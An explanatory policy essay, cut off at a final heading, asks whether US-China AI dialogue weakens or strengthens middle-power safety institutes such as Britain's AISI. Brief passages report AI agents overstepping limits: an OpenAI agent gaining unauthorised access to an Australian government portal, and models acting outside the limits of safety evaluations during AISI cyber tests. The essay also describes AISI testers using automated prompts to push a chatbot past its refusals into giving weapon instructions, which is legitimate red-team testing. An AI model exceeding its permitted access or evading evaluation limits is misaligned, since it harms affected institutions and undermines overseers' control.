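# Do AI agreements between great powers displace or strengthen the safety institutes of middle powers?

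## The safety institutes, the great powers and the question

A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain founded the first one in November 2023, and it now works with nine other members, including the European Union, in an international network. Companies in the United States and China build most of the models that the institutes want to test. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced their own dialogue on AI, which the US calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls the AI Dialogue (the SI Dialogue from here on). The question here is whether agreements of this kind leave the institutes of other countries with less money, authority, influence and access to models, or with more of all four.

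### How an institute tests a model

An institute's work begins when a developer gives it access to a model, often before the model is released (pre-release access). Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack. Others measure whether a determined user can get past its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests.

Both kinds appear in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from the London offices of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). In a safeguard test, four specialists asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step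 instructions. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. To measure ability, AISI used a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes a skilled human about 20 hours, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

Such tests cost money, and AISI warned in July 2026 that developers and policymakers may underestimate a model if they rely on low-budget ones (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model may fail to complete an attack only because it had too little computing time.

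The testers share their findings with the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies. It publishes some of its research and shares much of the rest only with selected agencies and companies. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

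AISI has no regulatory power, however, and cannot make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the developers' goodwill. Only new legislation would change that. Accounts differ on how much the developers share. AISI claims privileged access to their development approaches, while The Star reports that its researchers get no information about how companies train their leading models. Both can be true if the companies explain their safety work but keep the training details to themselves.

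### From Bletchley Park to a network of ten

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls that the pace of development surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and Japan followed in February 2024, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute. South Korea opened its own in November 2024, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and the international network first met that month.

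The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members in 2026 as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not among them. Chinese universities and research bodies launched a counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment has described it as a "loose coalition" and not an independent institute, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus essay by a young international relations graduate.

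In 2025 the safety institutes began to drop the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute in February and shifted its work towards security, such as the use of AI in cyber and chemical attacks. The United States renamed its institute in June, and the institutes' network took a new name in December.

### The American institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is still part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, but its priorities have changed. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, it now emphasizes competitiveness and national security: it tests adversaries' AI systems more, looks for hidden back doors, and surveys where people use foreign AI. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026,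 fits that description.

A month later, some of the government's testing work went elsewhere when an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The press soon reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI carry on and, as far as possible, publish. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August, but it is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the public had not seen it.

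CAISI also has a small budget. Congress gave it $10 million, according to a letter from Members of the U.S. House (2026), while the think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. If the reports about publication are right, institutes abroad now have an American partner that can tell them less, while agencies that work in secret take over part of the testing.

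### Seven bodies side by side

The table compares the bodies most relevant here. Its second column follows the Japanese Cabinet Office, which sorts foreign institutes into types and describes the mix Japan is aiming for. A dash means no confirmed entry.

| Body | Approach | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Government builds its own testing capacity | Directorate of the science ministry | £66m a year; £120m more announced October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary |
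| US: CAISI | Government builds its own testing capacity | Unit of NIST; a bill would write it into law | $10m, or $15m by another estimate | About 30 (2024) | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| EU: AI Office | Law and market rules | EU AI Act | – | – | Legal power to demand information and evaluate models |
| Japan: J-AISI | Benchmarks made with industry, plus government testing | Joint body of 12 ministries and agencies | ¥8.8bn (supplementary budget, fiscal 2025) | 31, some part-time; goal of 60, then 100 | Voluntary; memorandum with Anthropic |
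| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Open-source tools and the research community | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | – | About 30 planned (2024) | – |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Open-source tools and the research community | – | – | – | – |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Open-source tools and the research community | – | – | – | – |

Sources disagree even on the size of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute counts more than 100 technical staff, The Star puts its whole workforce at roughly 100, and Japan's Cabinet Office put it at over 200 in September 2025, including some 90 specialists. The totals presumably differ because some leave out policy and operations staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the extra £120 million but gives no period for the spending. Even without it, £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in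 The Star's report, or nearly nine times what Congress gave CAISI.

Japan is trying to catch up. Its institute's supplementary budget rose from ¥380 million in fiscal 2024 to ¥8.8 billion the year after, about £44 million at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate. Prime Minister Takaichi has told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, on the British model. But the Cabinet Office judges that the institute still lacks the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or test models by itself, and so has mostly written guides for companies, used the work of national laboratories and hired contractors.

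Japan's institute also has no right to access anyone's models. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* explains that it issues no fines or approvals. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its role as supporting public and private efforts, and its secretariat is part of a state technology agency. Its October 2025 memorandum with Anthropic covers shared evaluation methods, joint work on tools and exchanges of views. Going by the Cabinet Office's summary, the memorandum does not promise access to models before release.

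South Korea's safety institute has a firm basis in law, but that does not make it a regulator. It has its own article in the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Its existence is therefore more secure than that of AISI, a directorate that a British minister could reorganise without asking Parliament. The Act tasks the institute with researching risks and cooperating with others, and its first director, Kim Myung-joo, told The Asia Business Daily that it was not a regulator (*Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). At launch it had eight people on loan from ETRI, the state electronics research institute that houses it.

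Singapore and Canada have focused on shared methods. For the network, the Singaporean institute wrote about how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and users around it, rather than the model alone. The Canadian institute wrote about which details evaluators should publish and which they should withhold. This work needs little early access to secret models, so the two institutes probably have less to lose than AISI if an American company or official cuts off access.

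### Who counts as a middle power

Here, a great power means the United States or China, whose companies build the most capable models. A middle power is a state or bloc with substantial technical and diplomatic capacity but no lead at the AI frontier, such as the UK, the EU, Singapore, Japan, South Korea or Canada. The table includes CAISI for comparison and because it is the other institutes' American partner. Changes to CAISI matter here only if they affect those institutes.

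The EU fits awkwardly because it is a bloc, one of whose member states, France, has a separate institute in the network, and, more importantly, because its AI Office enforces a law. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that the office can require companies to supply information and documents, and can evaluate their models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The paper also notes that companies are reluctant to give access to a body that regulates them. They find it easier to invite in an ordinary institute, which doesn't regulate them, but they can also easily shut it out again.

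The EU still belongs in the comparison because its companies do not lead at the frontier and it depends on models from elsewhere. But its results need to be interpreted separately. If the AI Office kept its access after a US-China agreement while AISI lost some, the most likely explanation would be European law, and the result would be little evidence of how the agreement affects an institute without such a law to rely on.

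### Deals, partnerships and unilateral acts

The SI Dialogue is an agreement between the two great powers, and no middle power takes part. The United States has also signed memoranda with two middle powers, Japan and South Korea, partly to develop industry standards. As parties to these agreements, Japan and South Korea can ask for something in return, even though they are the weaker side. People often fail to distinguish between these two kinds of agreement when they talk about great powers squeezing out other countries.

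The United States can limit foreign access to American AI models without an agreement with any other country. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company cut off every customer to make sure it complied. In September, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

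That second episode fell in the same month as the announcement of the SI Dialogue, but the timing alone doesn't show that the dialogue caused it. The request concerned American companies and American reviews, and Washington could have made it without consulting Beijing. Attributing it to the dialogue would require other evidence, such as a term in the agreement or an official who gave the dialogue as the reason. Without such evidence, the episode indicates how heavily AISI depends on Washington. It also shows that the US government can interrupt a foreign institute's access when it chooses, and a future agreement with China might give it a reason to.

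Meetings such as the AI summits, and bodies such as the network, bring great and middle powers together and belong to none of these kinds. The effects of a deal may show up there, for instance if a great power sends fewer people or moves its work to other forums.

### What counts as an effect

Crowding out means that an agreement between great powers leaves a safety institute with less access, money, authority or influence than it would have had without the agreement. Enabling means that the agreement leaves it with more. The baseline is a world without the agreement, which may look quite different from the year before it was made.

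Takaichi ordered the expansion of Japan's institute in December 2025, nine months before the SI Dialogue was announced. If the institute reaches 60 or 100 people in the next few years, that growth belongs to the baseline, even though a simple before-and-after comparison would show it following the dialogue. The £120 million for AISI came a month after the announcement, and the Treasury justified it by the need to understand AI's abilities and risks. It should not count as enabling unless someone shows that ministers found the money because of the dialogue. A before-and-after comparison can also miss crowding out, because an institute's budget may rise but more slowly than it would have without the agreement.

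Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. The best available evidence is the plans governments made beforehand, the reasons they give for later decisions, and what happened to similar institutes that the agreement did not affect. All of these are weaker than an experiment, and because there are so few institutes and the dialogue is only months old, most conclusions will have to be tentative.

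Every case is assessed on four measures, two of which are access and resources. Access covers which models an institute can test, how early and how thoroughly, and how easily it can lose that permission. Resources are money, skilled staff and computing power. They directly affect quality, given AISI's warning about cheap tests.

An institute's authority depends on who relies on its results. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had AISI publish a letter in which it had briefed the government on the growing risks of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. Burnham was publicly building policy on the institute's judgement. CAISI may have lost authority,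 since an institute that must keep its findings to itself loses most of the people who could rely on them, even if its budget stays the same.

An institute has influence when it helps decide what gets discussed, what gets tested and by what standard. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Other governments may ignore these plans. An institute can have authority without much influence if everyone trusts its results but somebody else chooses the questions.

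The measures can move in different directions. Within about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, AISI lost early access to American models and regained it, was promised £120 million, and became the Prime Minister's public authority on the dangers of AI. Combining these changes in a single score would hide the loss of access, the change that an institute with no legal powers can do least about.

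## How a deal between two powers could weaken or strengthen a third party's institute

A US-China agreement on AI can affect a British or Japanese safety institute even if it doesn't mention the institute. Ministers may stop paying for tests that they expect others to run, and developers may have less time for the institute or be ordered to keep it out. The agreement may also create work that the two powers would rather give to an outsider. Each of these effects depends on several steps happening in turn, and most of the disagreement is about whether one particular step is realistic.

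### When other governments already pay for tests

The best-developed argument for crowding out comes from the study of military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) tried to explain why smaller NATO members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than larger ones. They treated defence as a public good, which benefits a whole group once anyone provides it. American forces that deter an attack on Western Europe protect Belgium whether or not Belgium pays. A government gains from its allies' spending much as it would from extra income, and it spends part of that gain on things other than defence.

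Olson and Zeckhauser's example has two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Alone, each would buy some defence, and Big Atlantis would buy more because it values defence more highly. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none. That extreme result disappears when Olson and Zeckhauser allow for the effect of the income Little Atlantis saves by relying on its ally, but the smaller country still pays less than its proportional share. Together, the two countries also buy too little defence, because each considers only its own benefit. In figures for 14 NATO members in 1964, countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national product on defence (a rank correlation of 0.49). The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%.

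*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) studied the same problem for anyone who contributes voluntarily, and analysed how far government provision "crowds out" private contributions. Its best-known result, as *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) explains, is that shifting income among contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged as long as the same people go on contributing. Those who gain income increase their contributions by exactly as much as those who lose income reduce theirs.

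Applied to AI testing, the argument would be that a deal leads the United States and China to test more models or share more of what they find. Other governments could use the results and would accept them in place of their own tests. Finance ministries would then cut their institute's budget or let it grow more slowly. The middle power wouldn't have to sign anything for this to happen. Olson and Zeckhauser thought most alliances may never reach a formal agreement, because a common danger is enough to make states treat each other as allies.

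The argument for displacement is weakest where it assumes that a great power's testing can replace a middle power's own. According to lecture slides from the University of Warwick, the alliance model requires one ally's forces to be a perfect substitute for another's. AI tests are much less interchangeable. If an American agency classifies its results, the Japanese government learns nothing from them. Even if the results are shared, a Japanese ministry may not want to rely on the American government's judgment that an American product is safe. An institute also gives its own government trained people to call on in an emergency. Olson and Zeckhauser expected less free riding where spending brings national benefits like these. Portugal, for example, had one of the smallest economies in NATO but spent 7.7% of its national product on defence while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

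They allowed for another exception, in times of great danger. Britain maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944, and may have increased it, even as American mobilisation strengthened the alliance. Ministers who regard advanced AI as an emergency might likewise keep paying for their own tests, however many the Americans run.

*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) identifies a more general problem with the model. The pure version implies that the share of people who give to charity falls towards zero as the economy grows, which does not happen. Similarly, once Britain and the United States had safety institutes, a government that cared only about the total amount of testing had good reason to save its money, but South Korea, Singapore, Canada and others founded institutes anyway. Complete crowding out by this route therefore looks unlikely, though slower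 growth in budgets remains possible and would be hard to detect.

### Attention, secrecy and terms

Extra money won't help an institute if the people it depends on are busy elsewhere. Developers' staff have to arrange access and respond to findings, and American officials may have to approve the access. If few people can do this work, and the White House gives priority to a channel with Beijing, the institute has to wait. The American side is thinly staffed. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for both delegations to pair senior officials with genuine technical experts, but CAISI, an obvious place to look for American experts, is small.

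A dialogue between governments would take little time from a company's own testing team. Developers also have reason to keep working with AISI because its findings help them fix their models. The more likely harm is delay, especially for institutes that reach American companies through American officials.

Secrecy could do more damage. If the two powers told each other about dangerous abilities they had found in their models, on condition that the information stay secret, officials might extend the secrecy to the models themselves. The two governments might also agree to keep the most capable systems from everyone else. Developers would comply, and an institute without legal powers could not force them to give it access. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, published in July 2025 by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, describes a "securitized" world in which Washington and Beijing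 restrict their best models and share them only with trusted partners. In that world, middle powers would have to make themselves indispensable and prove that they can prevent leaks.

Leicht, however, attributes this kind of lockdown to preparations for a war between the two powers, and an agreement should make war less likely. Washington can also restrict access without any deal, as AISI found in September 2026. A deal may also not cover access to US models, which MacCarthy and Schonander want kept off the agenda. Reserved access is therefore a serious danger mainly if the two powers agree to stop dangerous models from spreading. A narrower exchange of safety practices would give officials much less reason to shut anyone out.

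The two powers could also set the terms of testing for everyone else. If they agree which risks matter and how dangerous a model has to be before anyone must act, developers will probably organise their tests around those definitions. An institute with different definitions could still publish its results, but fewer people would act on them. A deal can also harm middle powers by leaving out governance. ORF Middle East's *Chips without architecture*, on the 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, argues that an understanding that covers computing power but not governance deepens the existing imbalance and leaves middle powers to fight over supply chains, model access and the rules for frontier models.

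Rivalry between two great powers gives middle powers some protection, because a great power that pushes too hard may drive a partner to the other side. An agreement between the two would weaken that protection. Washington already dislikes partners who keep their options open. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, discusses a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed a US statement on AI. The letter describes Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure AI supply chains, as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover projects that middle powers run among themselves. The draft is undated, and Reuters, which reported it, could not establish whether it would be sent.

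Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies usually have the advantage in bargaining, since the large ally loses more by withdrawing its contribution. That advantage depends on the large ally being unable to exclude the small one from the benefit. A company can cut off an institute's access to a model in minutes, so the advantage doesn't apply to bargaining over access. Middle powers have more leverage through their markets and supply chains. Brookings notes that American technology companies have changed their behaviour to keep access to the European market, and that the US industry relies on chipmaking equipment and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. The two powers could probably set the terms for tests that developers run voluntarily, but they would find it harder to override a condition of sale in a market as large as Europe's.

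### Work the two powers cannot easily do themselves

The most ambitious argument that a deal could strengthen a third country's institute is that the institute could check whether both powers comply. If the United States and China promised each other that their models would stay below some level of danger, each would want to verify the other's promise. But neither would let the other's officials examine its best models, and neither would believe a test that the other ran on itself. A competent institute from a third country could do the checking, provided both sides accepted it and gave it access.

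All of this assumes that the deal contains promises worth checking. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange of technical best practices and reject anything like an arms control agreement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan favours "AI safety in parallel", which he also presents as modest. Each country would do its safety work at home, so neither would need an inspector.

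The existing institutes might not be acceptable anyway. AISI works closely with British security agencies and belongs to a network that excludes China. Universities and private testers could also compete for the job. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in an August 2026 discussion generally agreed on the need for independent evaluation beyond the safety institutes.

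Demand for shared methods is more plausible, because even a modest dialogue could produce it. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks cover cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. Rivals can share such worries. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that nobody wants a powerful AI system to lie to its developers. But two governments that agree cyber abilities are a risk still have to decide what to measure and how much computing time to allow. Someone also has to write and test the procedure, and the institutes in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere have done this kind of work for years.

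However, a published method is a public good. American and Chinese laboratories can use a Singaporean procedure without paying for it, inviting its authors to a meeting or showing them a model. They can also write their own. An institute might gain influence by publishing its methods and get nothing else in return.

Finally, if an agreement improved relations and reduced American fears about China, officials might more readily approve foreign testers' access to models. They restrict models partly because they fear that China will learn from them, and every foreign tester is another possible source of leaks. In Leicht's "mercantilist" world, where the great powers want above all to sell AI, middle powers can buy access to frontier models, and restricting them makes little sense.

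Some restrictions have nothing to do with rivalry, though. Anthropic would still fear Mythos's hacking ability even if Washington and Beijing got on well. Better relations could even reduce an institute's funding. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that suspicion among allies can lead them to maintain larger forces, and a government that feels safer may see less need for its own testing programme.

### An illustration with numbers

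A small model shows how these effects combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

A state has a budget of 100. It spends g on testing and keeps 100 − g for everything else. The great powers provide testing worth G, which the state can use for free. It chooses g to maximise

ln(100 − g) + ln(g + G)

The logarithms mean that each extra unit of money or testing is worth less than the one before. At the best choice, the last unit is worth the same in either use, so 100 − g = g + G, which gives g = (100 − G)/2.

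Without a deal, G is 0 and the state spends 50 on testing. If the deal raises G to 40, the state cuts its own spending to 30, yet the testing available to it rises from 50 to 70. The institute loses two-fifths of its budget while the country becomes better informed. Crowding out in this sense is bad for the institute but not necessarily bad for safety.

The result depends heavily on who pays for the 40, and also on secrecy. If the state had to contribute all 40 from its own budget, it would cut its separate spending by the same amount, to 10, and the total would stay at 50. If the powers classified half of their findings, only 20 would be useful, and the state would spend 40. If they classified everything, it would go back to spending 50. Secrecy therefore protects an institute's budget from one kind of crowding out, because a government cannot rely on results it never sees, but it also threatens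 the institute's access.

Now suppose that the deal makes the state's own tests more valuable, for instance because both powers want to use its methods. Leave out the free testing for a moment, and let the state maximise

ln(100 − g) + A ln g

where A is the weight it gives to testing. The best choice is g = 100A/(1 + A). When A rises from 1 to 1.5, spending rises from 50 to 60.

A real deal could both raise demand for the institute's work and provide free testing. With A at 1.5 and 40 units of free testing, the state would spend 44, down from 50 before the deal. A would have to reach 1.8 to keep spending at 50. In this example, a moderate rise in demand wouldn't make up for the free testing, though a different starting point would give a different threshold.

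So far, every unit the state spends produces a usable test, but testers also need access to a model. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* separates cases where a result depends on everyone's total effort from cases where it depends on the smallest effort, the "weakest link". Testing a closed model resembles the weakest-link case because usable testing is the smaller of g and the institute's access. If access falls to 10 while the institute has 50 to spend, 40 is wasted, and raising the budget to 60 would only waste 10 more. If the state expected the limit to last, it would cut its spending to 10, so an institute that loses access can lose funding too.

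Access rarely falls that far for every model, because many strong Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Neither government can easily withdraw these models after release. An institute shut out by American developers could keep its staff working on Chinese models, but it would know much less about the closed American systems that its country's companies and hospitals may be using.

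### What to expect on the four measures

The mechanisms leave different traces. The table gives the most likely direction for each, assuming that its steps all happen.

| Mechanism | Access | Resources | Authority | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government relies on the powers' tests | Little change | Down | Down gradually as expertise shrinks | Down gradually |
| Bilateral channel takes up people's time | Slower | Little change | Little change | Down |
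| Powers reserve models or results | Down sharply | Steady at first, then down | Down | Down |
| Powers set the terms of testing | Little change | Little change | Down if the institute uses other definitions | Down |
| Powers need a tester both accept | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Agreed risks need shared methods | Little change | Up slightly | Up | Up |
| Less rivalry makes access less sensitive | Up | Steady, or down as urgency fades | Up if tests improve | Little change |

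If an institute's budget shrank but its access to models stayed the same, that would suggest ministers had decided to rely on other people's tests. Losing access while keeping its budget would suggest that a government had reserved the models for itself, whether or not there was a deal. Shared methods and imposed terms are harder to tell apart, since either could lead an institute in London and a laboratory in Beijing to run the same test. To distinguish them, one would need to know who wrote the test and whether the institute could have had it changed.

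### What middle powers are advised to do

Published advice to middle powers mostly concerns AI strategy as a whole, so some of its implications for a testing institute have to be inferred. The writers broadly agree that no middle power can match the United States or China, but they disagree about whether middle powers should still try to influence how those two countries build AI.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that foreign rules work only while few people in Washington notice them. Once a European requirement becomes a real burden, a developer can ask the US administration for help. Leicht also expects that a coalition that threatened the United States would fall apart, because each member would gain so much by defecting. Leicht would rather AI safety advocates help their own countries withstand AI misuse, protect their economies and plan for the technology's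 arrival. A middle power that grew strong this way might eventually regain some influence over AI development.

An institute would then test models mainly to warn its own government and companies about what they will face. Losing a say over international definitions would do it little harm. It would still need early access to models, because a warning is much less useful once criminals have the model.

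Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, sees more room for international action. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) recommend four approaches, beginning with specialising in one part of the AI supply chain. They conclude that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence but can have some control and leverage. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help other middle powers cooperate. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, goes further and wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, while accepting that this needs the support of the United States and China.

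Leicht thinks Britain cannot meet that condition. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) offers a partial answer by arguing that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious. Leicht rejects a similar defence of the proposed UN "red lines" for AI, which holds that they would be ready to use once governments took the subject seriously. Leicht argues that no US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. This objection is stronger against binding limits than against preparation. A tested method for measuring cyber abilities could be useful in a crisis even if Washington had refused every treaty.

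A Brookings paper prioritises capacity over global rules. Five American companies may together invest more than $700 billion in 2026, while the EU's tender for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money. The paper therefore proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would share what needs scale, including computing, major training runs and testing, and keep national control over how they use AI. Europe, Japan and South Korea would form the core, and Britain and Canada could join later. Governments would also commit part of their purchasing to the coalition's suppliers. EU public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year.

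Pooling money for tests may achieve less than it seems to. Take two states like the one in the illustration, each with a budget of 100 and each able to use the other's results. Each spends about 33 on testing, for a total of 67. If one gives the other 10, the giver's spending on tests falls to about 23 and the recipient's rises to about 43, so the total is still 67. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved this result. The Brookings plan might avoid the problem, because members would get access to shared facilities only in return for contributions. A state that stopped paying would lose that access, so it could no longer save money by relying on its neighbours.

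Proposals also differ on how close middle powers should stay to Washington. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should give both Washington and the leading laboratories commercial and strategic reasons to maintain its access to AI, while preparing to lose that access. AISI's skills would be a large part of what Britain offers. Brookings accepts cooperation with the United States but warns that if middle powers drop every independent project for fear of seeming anti-American, Washington will end up setting their priorities. It expects American pressure against a joint effort and wants the members to prepare by building reserves of chips and widening their choice of suppliers. It advises against threatening to withhold their own chipmaking equipment, a step that Leicht calls economically suicidal.

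## The US-China dialogue on AI, 2024 to 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The two governments do not mention safety institutes in their published statements on AI. But the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release, which is the institutes' main work.

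### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the talks were about military uses of AI, and Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from the risks of AI and how to address them into political and trade disputes. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations, but it may have reflected a lack of interest in Beijing in discussing tests, since a government that wanted to discuss them would probably have sent people who run them.

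In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither leader made the policy conditional on the other's. The two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A statement like this does little to displace or strengthen a safety institute, because it concerns procedures inside two nuclear commands, which foreign testers are unlikely to see, and includes no means of checking them.

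### The Beijing summit of May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public. The company shared the model with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, to help them strengthen their defences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. For a time, a British institute could therefore examine an American model that worried the Chinese government, which had no access to it.

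Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments on AI. The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It does mention Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

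After the summit, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on AI best practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This description of the talks should worry the institutes more than any other, since officials might cut off foreign testers along with other outsiders. But the AI clauses that the two governments published in September contain no such protocol.

### What the two governments published in September

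On 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi met at the White House, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Beijing had agreed to a channel by the end of Xi's visit.

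Each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in full, with AI seventh of the eight items. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI clause from the American list.

| Point | American text | Chinese text | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
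| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" | To hold talks |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits | To exchange views |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | To meet again; no agenda |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | To set one up; no date |
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence | AI | None in common |
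| Testing bodies | None named | None named | None |
| Third countries | None named in the AI clause | None named in the AI clause | None |

The American and Chinese accounts differ only slightly. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses only "AI". It matters more that both governments promised little. They agreed to meet again and to set up a channel, and could do both without changing how anyone builds, tests or releases a model. Neither commitment provides for inspections or penalties.

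The US and China can build a working institution when they want one, as the Board of Trade shows. They chartered it in May, and by September it had a working group on agriculture and a list of tariff recommendations covering $30 billion of goods in each direction. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the Washington summit, though some experts valued the small steps because working groups can stop problems from escalating.

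The incident channel is the more concrete of the two promises, but the governments haven't said what it is for. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) observed that the White House had not defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that nobody knew what kind of notice each side would give the other. The definition matters a good deal to third countries. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Under a narrow definition, Washington would have no reason to tell Beijing about such a case. Under a broad one, Beijing might hear of it through the channel, while Australia would have to rely on some other arrangement.

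Safety institutes can also come across incidents themselves. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published just before the Washington summit, lists models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot among those that acted outside the limits of safety evaluations, and links to an AISI incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's cyber tests. An institute may therefore learn of a problem before either great power does. To warn Beijing, it would have to go through its own foreign ministry or ask the Americans to pass the message on.

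### Who does the talking

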